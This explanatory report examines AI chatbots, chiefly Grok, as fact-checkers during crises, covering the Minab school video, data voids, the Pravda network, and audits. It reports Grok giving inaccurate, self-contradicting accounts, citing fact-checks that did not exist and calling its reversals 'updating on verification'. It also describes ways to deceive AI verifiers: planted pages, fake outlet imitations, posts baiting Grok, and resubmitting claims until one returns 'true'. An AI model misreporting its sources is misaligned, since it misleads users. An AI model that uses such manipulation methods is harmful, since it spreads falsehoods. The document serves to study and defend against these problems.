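Grok made the opposite mistake with footage from Minab, attributing a real video to earlier attacks. Chandra (2026) collected its answers in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Grok first said that the video showed the 2014 Peshawar attack. Asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the clip. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car, and that there had been no US-Israeli strike on an Iranian school. It told other users that the video came from a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. Within about a day, it was also telling users that the footage was recent and from Minab. When users accused it of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification".

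Some X users also claimed that the Minab footage was old. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that such posts seem to have shaped Grok's answers. DW debunked a viral post that made the Peshawar claim. It is hard to say how much Grok was repeating the posts and how much people were repeating Grok.

While Grok was giving these answers, it was also repeating the correct one from a human source. Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, began checking the footage within hours of the strike and traced the key videos to the school. ASL19 found that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages, and the school strike was the most prominent subject. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations over the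 same weeks.

ASL19 was counting citations of its own work, and an answer that cites a fact-check can still be wrong. The numbers are also small compared with the demand. In the 2025 war, DFRLab found about 130,000 posts by Grok on the conflict in four days. Nearly half dealt with verification, which is some 16,000 a day. The 214 mentions on Factnameh's busiest day would be about 1% of that. Grok also drew on other fact-checkers and news organisations, so the share of its answers that rested on human checks was certainly higher, though nobody has measured it.

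Sources differ on the death toll at the school. According to New Lines Magazine, a Red Crescent spokesperson reported at least 108 dead on the day of the strike, and the figure had risen to 153 a day later. ASL19 reports that 160 children and five staff were killed. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), an assessment by a group that investigates civilian harm, lists at least 157 killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded.

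### Repeating human checks or replacing them

The evidence needed to check recycled footage already exists in the form of an earlier copy. People can verify a new, genuine video of a recognisable place as soon as someone matches it to a map, as several people did at Minab on the day of the strike. A newly made fake is harder to check because it has no earlier copy. If it shows a destroyed airport, for example, someone may have to show that the airport is still standing.

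Missing evidence does not explain all of Grok's mistakes about the Minab video, because some of its wrong answers came while its other replies were citing Factnameh. The delay that mattered there was between a person publishing a check and the chatbot using it, and it varied from one reply to the next. In the airport case, that delay was about a minute.

Fact-checkers can control some of that gap. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. A blocked page may never reach the chatbot. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that volunteers who write Community Notes may lack the tools to judge AI-generated video. A bot that copies their notes will also copy their mistakes.

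A chatbot that ran actual image searches on every video, and compared the video with satellite pictures and shadows, could do much of a fact-checker's work in the first hour. The newest models have some of these abilities. Four of the five models in Zhang and Wang's test almost never accepted a photograph from the wrong continent, so they might well have rejected Peshawar as the site of the Minab video. But the best of them accepted a third of the wrong places nearby, and rubble offers fewer clues to its location than a street does.

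Progress has also been uneven between products. In September 2026, people asked several chatbots about an altered photograph of a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, Copilot said there was too little evidence, and Grok repeatedly called it authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). The original was available from the photo agency Getty, so a good search could find it.

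Better search will not help when the answer is not in the image or video. Three people could locate the Minab school within a day, but the video did not show who had fired the missiles. Airwars attributes the strike to at least two alleged US missiles. As of June, more than three months later, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, saying only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base next door.

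## How are AI verifiers deceived or misused during a crisis?

Grok's answers about the fake airport video improved once a Community Note gave the bot accurate information to repeat. An attacker can exploit this dependence by supplying false information. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists 32 risks of automated fact-checking, 15 of which involve deliberate attacks. It traces each attack from its cause to a wrong output and then to the harm. An attacker may tamper with the evidence the system finds online, or with the claim it receives, and then publicise the wrong verdict. Community Notes relies on volunteers, so a coordinated group can also try to swing its ratings.

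Yajima and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of these attacks is. Their taxonomy is useful for sorting the known cases, but it is not evidence that such cases are common.

### Why the first hours are the weakest point

A *data void* is a subject that people search for but on which little reliable material exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) lists breaking news among five kinds of void that propagandists exploit. A violent attack sends many people to search engines before reporters have published much, and the engines favour recent pages. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups went online before any official information, and people who searched for the town's name found those claims.

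The same planted pages influence a chatbot's answer far more soon after a rumour starts than they do later. Suppose ten websites repeat the false claim about the collapsed bridge, and a chatbot reads five pages picked at random from everything published on the subject. An hour after the rumour starts, there are only five accurate pages, so two-thirds of the pages it could pick are false. By the next day there are 195 accurate pages, and the false share has fallen to about 5%.

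planted pages among the five, after an hour: 5 × 10 ÷ 15 = 3.3

planted pages among the five, the next day: 5 × 10 ÷ 205 = 0.2

Real search engines don't pick at random. They favour established outlets, but that helps only once those outlets have published something.

To test how little planted material it takes to influence chatbots, Guerra's team created 56 data voids (topics with little or no online information), published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers. The chatbots cited or used its content in 29.6% of answers and just listed the link in the rest of that 31%. Only 26.8% of the cited or used material came with a warning.

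answers passing on planted material without a warning: 29.6% × (1 − 0.268) = 22%

Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. But the researchers chose subjects with almost no coverage besides the planted page, while a real emergency soon attracts genuine reports as well as false ones. The 22% figure would therefore be a poor forecast for a major bombing, though it may be more accurate for a flood in a small town that no national newspaper has covered yet.

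### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots in this way is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming*, which means filling the web with falsehoods so that they end up in the training data or search results of the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots.

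In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objecting that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

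In its own test on 22 April 2025, Alyukov's team put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repeats = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 made a less obvious mistake by treating the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports". Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

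The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained the links better than grooming did. They argued that ordinary users were unlikely to see such answers, because this requires a very specific question, a poorly covered subject and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. In the hour after an explosion, however, almost every question is specific and concerns a poorly covered subject, so the first two conditions are already met.

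The two sides also agree more than they seem to. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), whose author co-wrote the NewsGuard report, likewise describes propaganda that exploits gaps in online information. They disagree mostly about whether the network's owners are deliberately targeting chatbots, but a false answer is just as harmful to the person who gets it if nobody planned it.

A later audit by the British think tank Demos looked beyond the Pravda sites, analysing 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them.

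The highest failure rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The organisation commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and both repeated claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Some of those claims were contested rather than false, so the share of answers containing a falsehood must be lower.

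### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard used claims that fact-checkers had already covered. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia since December 2025, along with its fact-checks of them. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their search results.

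NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened by rejecting the claim, analysed the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake in the question.

The AI summaries did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing did so for fewer than half.

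NPR then compared AI chatbots and AI search summaries with ordinary search results. It counted a search as a complete failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By the equivalent measure for AI answers, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and summaries failed more often. The summaries' higher failure rate matters in an emergency because people see summaries without asking for them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" summaries gave useful context. Microsoft stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent it, but this doesn't prevent failures on new rumours.

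| Audit | Answers | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian body | About 17% supported or amplified them |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 from chatbots | State-spread claims with published fact-checks | About 25% did not fully debunk them |
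| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated them |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that reliable coverage matters a great deal. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack in which AI tools gave wrong information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The 5% in the first row fits this pattern less well, since most of the questions in that test were obscure. The audits also used different models and counted different things, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to coverage.

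None of the four tested a claim in its first hours. The NPR result is the best evidence that chatbots resist state propaganda once somebody has debunked it. The GDI result is probably closer to what happens before a claim is debunked.

### Imitations of trusted outlets

Some planted material succeeds because it carries a respected name. In NPR's test, researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, which a hurried reader may never reach.

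NewsGuard found a similar case in which Copilot cited a website, AmigoNews.net, for the false claim that eight million people in Taiwan had signed a petition against the president. French investigators had identified the site as one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees. When asked about the petition in NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

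Fake articles attributed to real news outlets should be among the easiest deceptions for a machine to catch, even in the first hour. Confirming that a bridge is still standing may require an engineer, but a chatbot can check whether Le Point ran a story by searching its website, where the evidence is available almost immediately. A chatbot that quotes a newspaper without finding the article on the newspaper's own site has skipped a check that takes seconds.

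### Posts written to provoke an answer

Attackers can also manipulate the question instead of the evidence. *Prebunk* (2026), published on 29 September by the US fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes a series of fake New York Post headlines posted on X by an account labelled parody. The account tagged Grok in each post, often demanding a yes-or-no answer. One post paired a headline about a knife attack on a Jewish teacher with a caption claiming that the teacher had faked it. Its photograph came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation.

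When a post asks a yes-or-no question about a fake headline and a mislabelled photograph, neither answer is safe. "Yes" endorses the smear, while "no" can be taken as confirmation that the headline and photograph are genuine. An accurate reply would say that the newspaper never published the headline and that the photograph shows something else. Another post in the series asked Grok to begin with a man's religious background, so the conversation would be about religion whatever the bot replied.

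The wording of a question can steer a chatbot even when nobody intends it to, as the tests with false premises showed. In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War*, Factnameh describes an audit of five language models that it ran with its partner Gazzetta. Some models resisted the framing of a question, while others adopted its vocabulary and its account of cause and effect. Factnameh thinks Grok's answers during the Iran war follow the second pattern.

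Viral posts can have the same effect as planted pages, because Grok draws on X as well as the web. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News warns that this makes Grok prone to getting fact-checks wrong when a false claim is popular. A crisis makes the problem worse, because in the first hour after an explosion X may have thousands of posts about it while news sites have only a few lines.

### AI verdicts as proof of a false claim

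The scenario that Yajima and colleagues describe in most detail concerns an earthquake. Someone wants to spread the claim that the earthquake was artificial, so they submit it to an automated checker again and again, with small changes of wording, until it returns "true". They then post the claim with the verdict attached. If the checker wrongly accepts the claim 3% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one "true" in 50 attempts is

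1 − 0.97^50 = 78%

A checker that is right 97% of the time can still be used to endorse a false claim, because readers see one screenshot of a wrong answer and not the 49 or so correct answers. How well this works depends on how much a chatbot's answers vary. In Alyukov's test, repeated answers to the same question differed on whether to support the false claim about 3–4% of the time for three of the chatbots and 17% of the time for Gemini.

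Most documented cases have needed no such effort. The man who posted the fake airport video invited viewers to ask Grok, and Grok gave some of them the answer he wanted. Factnameh found that users often took Grok's wrong answers about the Iran war as confirmation and shared them.

In October 2025, Grok spent days telling users that current aerial footage broadcast by MSNBC was from 2017, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI*. The error spread to US senator Ted Cruz and other prominent accounts, who accused the channel of lying. Cruz later deleted his post. Grok had cited "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and a Community Note that raters had never approved.

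The most troubling part of the case is that Grok treated the unapproved note as an established correction, although X had not displayed it to the public. Anyone who can propose a note may therefore be able to influence the chatbot without persuading any raters.

### Coordinated rating of Community Notes

The cross-viewpoint rule blocks the simplest kind of manipulation, in which members of one political camp all approve the same note. A group can get round the rule only if its accounts seem to disagree with one another.

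A single group could fake agreement between opposing viewpoints on X's Community Notes, because X infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford University and X's own Community Notes team, used X's real data to simulate one group controlling accounts with rating histories on both sides of the viewpoint scale. When these accounts all supported the same note, fewer than ten ratings could lift up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the display threshold. The tactic could not lift notes that raters had firmly rejected. Notes with few ratings were the easiest to move, and all notes have few ratings in the first hours of a crisis.

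The simulation left out X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires helpful ratings from both sides of the scale. After the study, X added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X asked to rate notes, a group that attackers can't choose. If the two scores differ too much, X keeps the note hidden.

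A coordinated group may prefer hiding a correction to promoting a false one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published software on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When 5% to 20% of raters acted in bad faith, they could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The software discards raters who keep disagreeing with the final decisions. This filter worked while bad-faith raters were below about 10%, but failed above roughly 12% because they had shifted the consensus it uses as its standard.

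Even 12% would be more than a thousand of the simulated raters, which is a large conspiracy. But in a crisis the group doesn't have to bury a note for good. By the formula for late notes, a twelve-hour delay destroys about three-quarters of a note's effect on reposts:

1 − 2^(−12/5.75) = 76%

Partisanship can also delay notes even when no one plans it, because contributors tend to rate posts they disagree with, according to research cited by Laprevotte. Both manipulation studies used simulations, and neither identified a real campaign that had succeeded on X.

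### Defences and the time they take

Source lists take almost no time to use because someone draws them up in advance. GDI proposes that chatbots exclude a regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states. Chatbots do not always exclude even the obvious sites. The EU blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, yet most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian state media, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

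A list of banned sites will miss one that somebody sets up on the morning of an attack. A list of approved sites avoids that problem but leaves out sources that matter most in a local disaster. *MEDIAREF* (2026), a study of AI-written background checks on news outlets, found that models often produced little useful information about less prominent outlets, which may be trustworthy on local issues. Neither kind of list catches errors by good outlets. NewsGuard gives The Telegraph a trust score of 75 out of 100 and News.com.au a score of 100, but both carried the false cargo-plane story.

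Requiring independent confirmation protects better against a network of copies. Suppose each outlet is wrong about a breaking story one time in ten. Two outlets that did their own reporting would both be wrong one time in a hundred, but two that copied the same source would still both be wrong one time in ten. A verifier should therefore count the Pravda network's 150 sites as repeats of whatever they copied. The cargo-plane story also fails this test because it rested on one misread flight-tracking screenshot, however many outlets carried it.

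The drawback is the wait for the second report. In the bridge example, a strict system would have answered "cannot be verified" until the roads authority published its photograph at 15:50, which would have been correct the whole time. By the formula for late notes, a correction delayed by two hours keeps nearly four-fifths of its possible effect on reposts, then loses about 11% of what remains with each further hour.

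Human approval takes longest. By the same formula, a correct note loses about half its benefit during the typical six-hour wait for ratings, but the rating stage also keeps most wrong notes from appearing. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that requiring more ratings or a higher score would make manipulation harder but delay notes. Their check on contributors whom X has asked to rate is meant to avoid this trade-off, because other people can keep rating as before.

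Chatbots have no such approval stage, and people couldn't approve thousands of Grok's replies a day. They could approve its sources instead, for instance by letting it cite only notes that have passed the vote. That would have removed one of the false sources it relied on for its MSNBC answer, without delaying the reply.

Fact-checkers can fill some data voids before a crisis starts. Yajima and colleagues note that claims of an artificial earthquake and footage of old tsunamis circulate in Japan whenever a massive earthquake strikes. Fact-checkers can publish pages on these rumours now, so that search engines already have them when the next earthquake comes. ASL19 recommends ClaimReview, a standard format that labels the claim and the verdict so that software can find them. This works only for rumours that recur. When a new suspect is falsely named, a search will find no reliable information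 about the claim, and usually only the police can provide it.

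## What does a wrong verdict cost, and when is it better to wait?

An AI verifier that endorses a false rumour helps it spread. Wrongly rejecting a true claim can be worse in an emergency because the claim may be a warning. Suppose a resident posts that the river has broken through an embankment, and a neighbour asks a chatbot whether this is true. The chatbot finds no reports and answers that it is false, so the neighbour stays at home. Such errors also discredit real evidence. Grok, for example, misidentified genuine video of the bombed school in Minab as footage from Peshawar or Kabul.

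### Many doubted posts are true

Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false in Wack and Warren's sample, it called 51.4% true. The share was 50.8% for war and geopolitics and 53.2% for crime, law and safety. If Grok's verdicts were right, a checker that always answered "false" would have been wrong about half the time on these posts.

Grok's verdicts are a shaky standard, so Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to judge a sample of 600 records. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgments instead moves the share of true posts only slightly, to 50.2%. The overall share is therefore steadier than the individual verdicts. If Perplexity was right every time the two disagreed, a fifth of Grok's "false" verdicts were wrong debunks:

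19,042 × 48.6% × 20.2% ≈ 1,870 posts

The real number could be lower, because Perplexity makes mistakes too, or higher, because two bots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

Community Notes cannot show readers that a doubted post is accurate. Contributors can write a note calling a post "not misleading", but X's software never gives such a note Helpful status. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these notes on the questioned posts, 27.3% of all the notes there, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" in 60.6% of their ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading.

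X stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022 because raters often said the post didn't need a note. It resumed later that year but withheld Helpful status, which it says it plans to allow eventually. The block is one setting in the scoring code, so removing it would be easy. Deciding which notes to display would be harder in a crisis, because a note confirming that a road is open can be out of date within the hour.

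Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", and that the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, a US news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and confirmed the claim in 73.7% of its checks in the data. A resident who doubts a genuine evacuation warning will probably have to rely on the authorities or a chatbot to confirm it, which makes a chatbot more dangerous when it wrongly calls such a warning false.

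### How readers respond to wrong verdicts

Two experiments have measured how AI verdicts affect people's judgment of political headlines. Neither used emergency warnings, and both used models that OpenAI has since replaced.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the older experiment, in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Control groups saw only the headlines. The other groups saw human fact-checks, saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or could choose to see ChatGPT's by clicking a button.

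ChatGPT 3.5, answering without searching the web, correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It did badly on the true ones, confirming three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about 13.

*Discernment* is the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. It was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's checks than in the control group, but that difference could easily be chance. The harm was clearer in two cases. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The first result is based on only four headlines and the second on only two.

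Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. So readers gained most from being told that a headline was true, which Community Notes cannot display.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used a much better model, GPT-5.1 with web search. They recruited 705 Americans for two experiments. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The researchers gave one chatbot left-leaning news sources and instructions to reflect left-leaning views, and built a right-leaning equivalent. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one.

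The table shows the average change in trust after the conversation.

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said "true" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot said "false" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, and the chatbot said "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, and the chatbot said "false" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot said "true" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
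| False, and the chatbot said "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong debunk lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Endorsing a false headline had a smaller effect, raising trust by only a third to a little over half as much as a correct debunk lowered it. The chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, so the figures for wrong verdicts come from far fewer conversations than those for correct ones. The headlines the chatbots got wrong may also have been unusual in ways that affected readers. Nobody re-rated a headline without using a chatbot, so a little of each change may come from being asked twice.

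Politics made little difference to how persuasive a chatbot was. A chatbot that people saw as far from their views was less persuasive only when it confirmed a true headline that was also far from their views. This fits the earlier finding by Renault, Mosleh and Rand that AI fact-checks shift beliefs about as much as professional ones do. It also means that people who dislike a chatbot's politics can still be misled by its mistakes.

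### A rule for when to wait

A checker who isn't sure can answer now or wait for better evidence. Waiting makes the verdict more reliable but leaves fewer people to influence. A simple model estimates when waiting stops being worthwhile. It is only an illustration, and its one measured input is how quickly reposts fade.

Let a correct verdict given now be worth 1 and a wrong one −1. If the checker has a chance *p* of being right, the verdict is worth on average

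p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose the value halves every *h* hours, and that after a wait of *d* hours the chance of being right has risen to *q*. The later verdict is worth (2q − 1) × 2^(−d/h), which is more than the early one if

d < h × log₂((2q − 1) ÷ (2p − 1))

Take a checker who is 70% sure now and expects to be 95% sure once the evidence arrives, and use the repost half-life of 5.75 hours for *h*:

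5.75 × log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.40) = 6.7 hours

So the checker should wait if the evidence is likely to arrive within about six and a half hours, and otherwise answer now. If a wrong verdict does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the two values become 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 and 0.70 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.10, and the limit rises to

5.75 × log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.10) = 17.8 hours

The limit depends heavily on how sure the checker is at the start. The table assumes 95% certainty after the wait.

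| Chance of being right now | Longest worthwhile wait if a wrong verdict costs as much as a right one gains | If it costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5 hours | no limit |
| 70% | 6.7 hours | 17.8 hours |
| 80% | 3.4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 90% | 1.0 hour | 1.6 hours |

"No limit" means that the early verdict does more harm than good on average, so the checker should never give it. If a wrong verdict does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, this happens whenever the chance of being right is below *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). When *c* is 2, that threshold is 67%.

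In the bridge example, the reporter who notices the video at 14:40 has to wait 70 minutes for the roads authority's photograph. A reporter who is 70% sure that the bridge is standing should wait, since 70 minutes is far below either limit. One who is 90% sure should speak at once if the two errors are equally harmful, and wait if a mistake is twice as harmful.

#### What the rule leaves out

Some harm happens at a single moment instead of tapering off over time. If the ambulance driver reaches the turning for the bridge at 15:10, a verdict is as useful at 15:09 as at 14:41, but useless at 15:11. A checker who knows of such a deadline should keep gathering evidence until just before it and then give the best available answer. At Southport, the deadline was the evening of the riot, and the police issued their denial almost eight hours before it.

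The imbalance can also be much greater than two to one. If wrongly dismissing a flood warning does 100 times as much harm as correctly dismissing a false alarm does good, a checker needs to be 99% sure (100 ÷ 101) before calling the warning false. It can confirm the warning with much less certainty, because an unnecessary evacuation usually does less harm than a drowning. A chatbot that applies the same standard of evidence to "true" and "false" verdicts will therefore be too quick to dismiss warnings.

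Some of the harm from a wrong verdict falls on people who never asked the question. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. Xenophobic or transphobic abuse that follows such a verdict doesn't fade when people stop reposting it, and a correction doesn't undo the abuse. Screenshots of a wrong verdict can also outlast the retraction, which the rule overlooks by assuming that a wrong verdict loses its force as fast as a right one.

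A larger audience raises the stakes but doesn't change the limit, because more readers multiply the good and the harm equally. A typical Grok reply gets a few dozen views, while a Community Note can get a million, so extra care is worth far more before a note appears.

Checkers rarely know when the evidence will come. The median false rumour in Zubiaga's study took 14 hours to settle, and the false name at Southport took 19 hours. Under the rule, a checker 70% sure that the name was wrong would have done better to say so immediately than to stay silent until the denial. But the rule treats silence as the only alternative to a verdict, and the checker could instead have said that the police had named nobody.

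### What can be done in the meantime

#### Saying that a claim is unconfirmed

An "unconfirmed" reply takes seconds, but its effect on readers is hard to predict. In two experiments by He and colleagues, trust in false headlines fell when chatbots answered "unverifiable". For true headlines, the same answer lowered trust about two-thirds as much as a wrong debunk in one experiment and slightly raised it in the other. In a study by DeVerna and colleagues, uncertain answers instead increased both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them.

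The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information on whether it had happened, which a reader could take as a mild endorsement. GPT-5.1 opened with the label "Unverifiable", which sounds more like a rejection. Neither experiment compared the two wordings, and the models, the headlines and the way people used the chatbots also differed between the experiments.

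A bare "unverifiable" is a risky reply to a flood warning because some readers will take it to mean "false". It would be more useful to say that no authority has confirmed the breach yet and name the agency that would know. The reply should also advise people near the river to act as if the warning were true until that agency answers, which is sound advice whether or not the breach is real.

Cameron Martel, a marketing researcher at Johns Hopkins University whom Glauser interviewed, suggests that AI systems should pass breaking news and other hard claims to human fact-checkers. That would help with old footage but not with a new explosion, because a human checker would also have to wait for evidence.

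#### Slowing reposts

If a platform slowed reposting, a correction could prevent more of the spread. Suppose a delay doubled the half-life from 5.75 hours to 11.5. For a false rumour that takes 14 hours to settle, 43% of the reposts would still be to come when the correction appears, up from 18%. The longest worthwhile wait would also double, from 6.7 hours to about 13.5 for the checker who starts at 70%.

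The closest field evidence is on reminders, which reduce sharing without delaying it. Glauser describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested ads encouraging people to think about accuracy before sharing. In a Facebook trial with 33 million users, the ads reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among people who had shared misinformation before. On Twitter, with over 157,000 users, the reduction was up to 6.3%. The Facebook trial measured only the hour after people saw the ad, while the Twitter trial ran for days to weeks.

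These effects are much smaller than that of a visible note, which cuts later reposts by 46% to 61%. But a reminder needs no verdict, so it can work before anyone has checked the claim. By the formula for late notes, a note that appears after 18 hours prevents about 7% of a post's reposts, only slightly more than the best result on Twitter. The comparison is rough because the ads reached people who had shared misinformation before, while the note figure covers everyone who might repost.

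A compulsory delay is harder to justify than a reminder. If about half of doubted posts are true, slowing all of them would delay many accurate reports, including warnings. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), an expert body that the UK regulator Ofcom was legally required to set up, says there may be "even greater threats from overreacting" than from misinformation. A platform could reduce this harm by exempting emergency services' accounts, but that wouldn't help a resident who is the first to see an embankment break.

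#### Official notices

A platform can place a statement from the police or a flood agency at the top of people's feeds and search results. Unlike a note, the statement reaches people no matter which copy of the rumour they saw, even if they saw it in a private group. It can also confirm a true warning.

Most of the evidence for such notices is indirect. President Roosevelt's address reduced belief in the Pearl Harbor rumour without ending it. In Martel's study of over 14,000 Americans, warning labels from fact-checkers cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, they still cut sharing by more than 16%. That is encouraging for a case like Southport, where many people distrusted the source, but a label on a headline in a survey is very different from a police notice on the evening of a riot.

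A notice also depends on what information officials have released. At Southport, a platform could have shown the few details that police released on the first evening, but it could not have shown a denial of the rumoured name until the next day.

#### One correction for every copy

Once somebody has settled a claim, a platform can attach the correction to every copy. In the earlier example of a note that appears after two hours, attaching it to every copy instead of one post would raise the share of the rumour's reposts it prevents from 19% to 48%.

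Software can find exact copies of pictures by *hash matching*, which turns each file into a short code and compares the codes. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a UK ministerial statement, describes using the method to find known child abuse and terrorist material. It can also find reposts of an old video. Rewritten text needs a looser comparison, and Arora and colleagues' system for matching notes to text posts was right in 72.6% of the cases they checked.

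The waiting rule suggests having a person review those matches. Raising the accuracy from 72.6% to 95% is worth a delay of up to

5.75 × log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.452) = 5.7 hours

and a person can judge a single match in a minute or two. The number of copies would set the limit, and software could put the most widely viewed ones first. A platform should also make each correction easy to withdraw everywhere at once, because matching spreads a wrong verdict as efficiently as a right one.

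### What the law requires of platforms

Some crisis duties in the UK are new and already in force. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (June 2026) sets out measures for social media and other services where users share content. Ofcom issued the measures on 12 October and they took effect on 2 November 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's tracker of the legislation. Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists the previous codes as superseded on that date.

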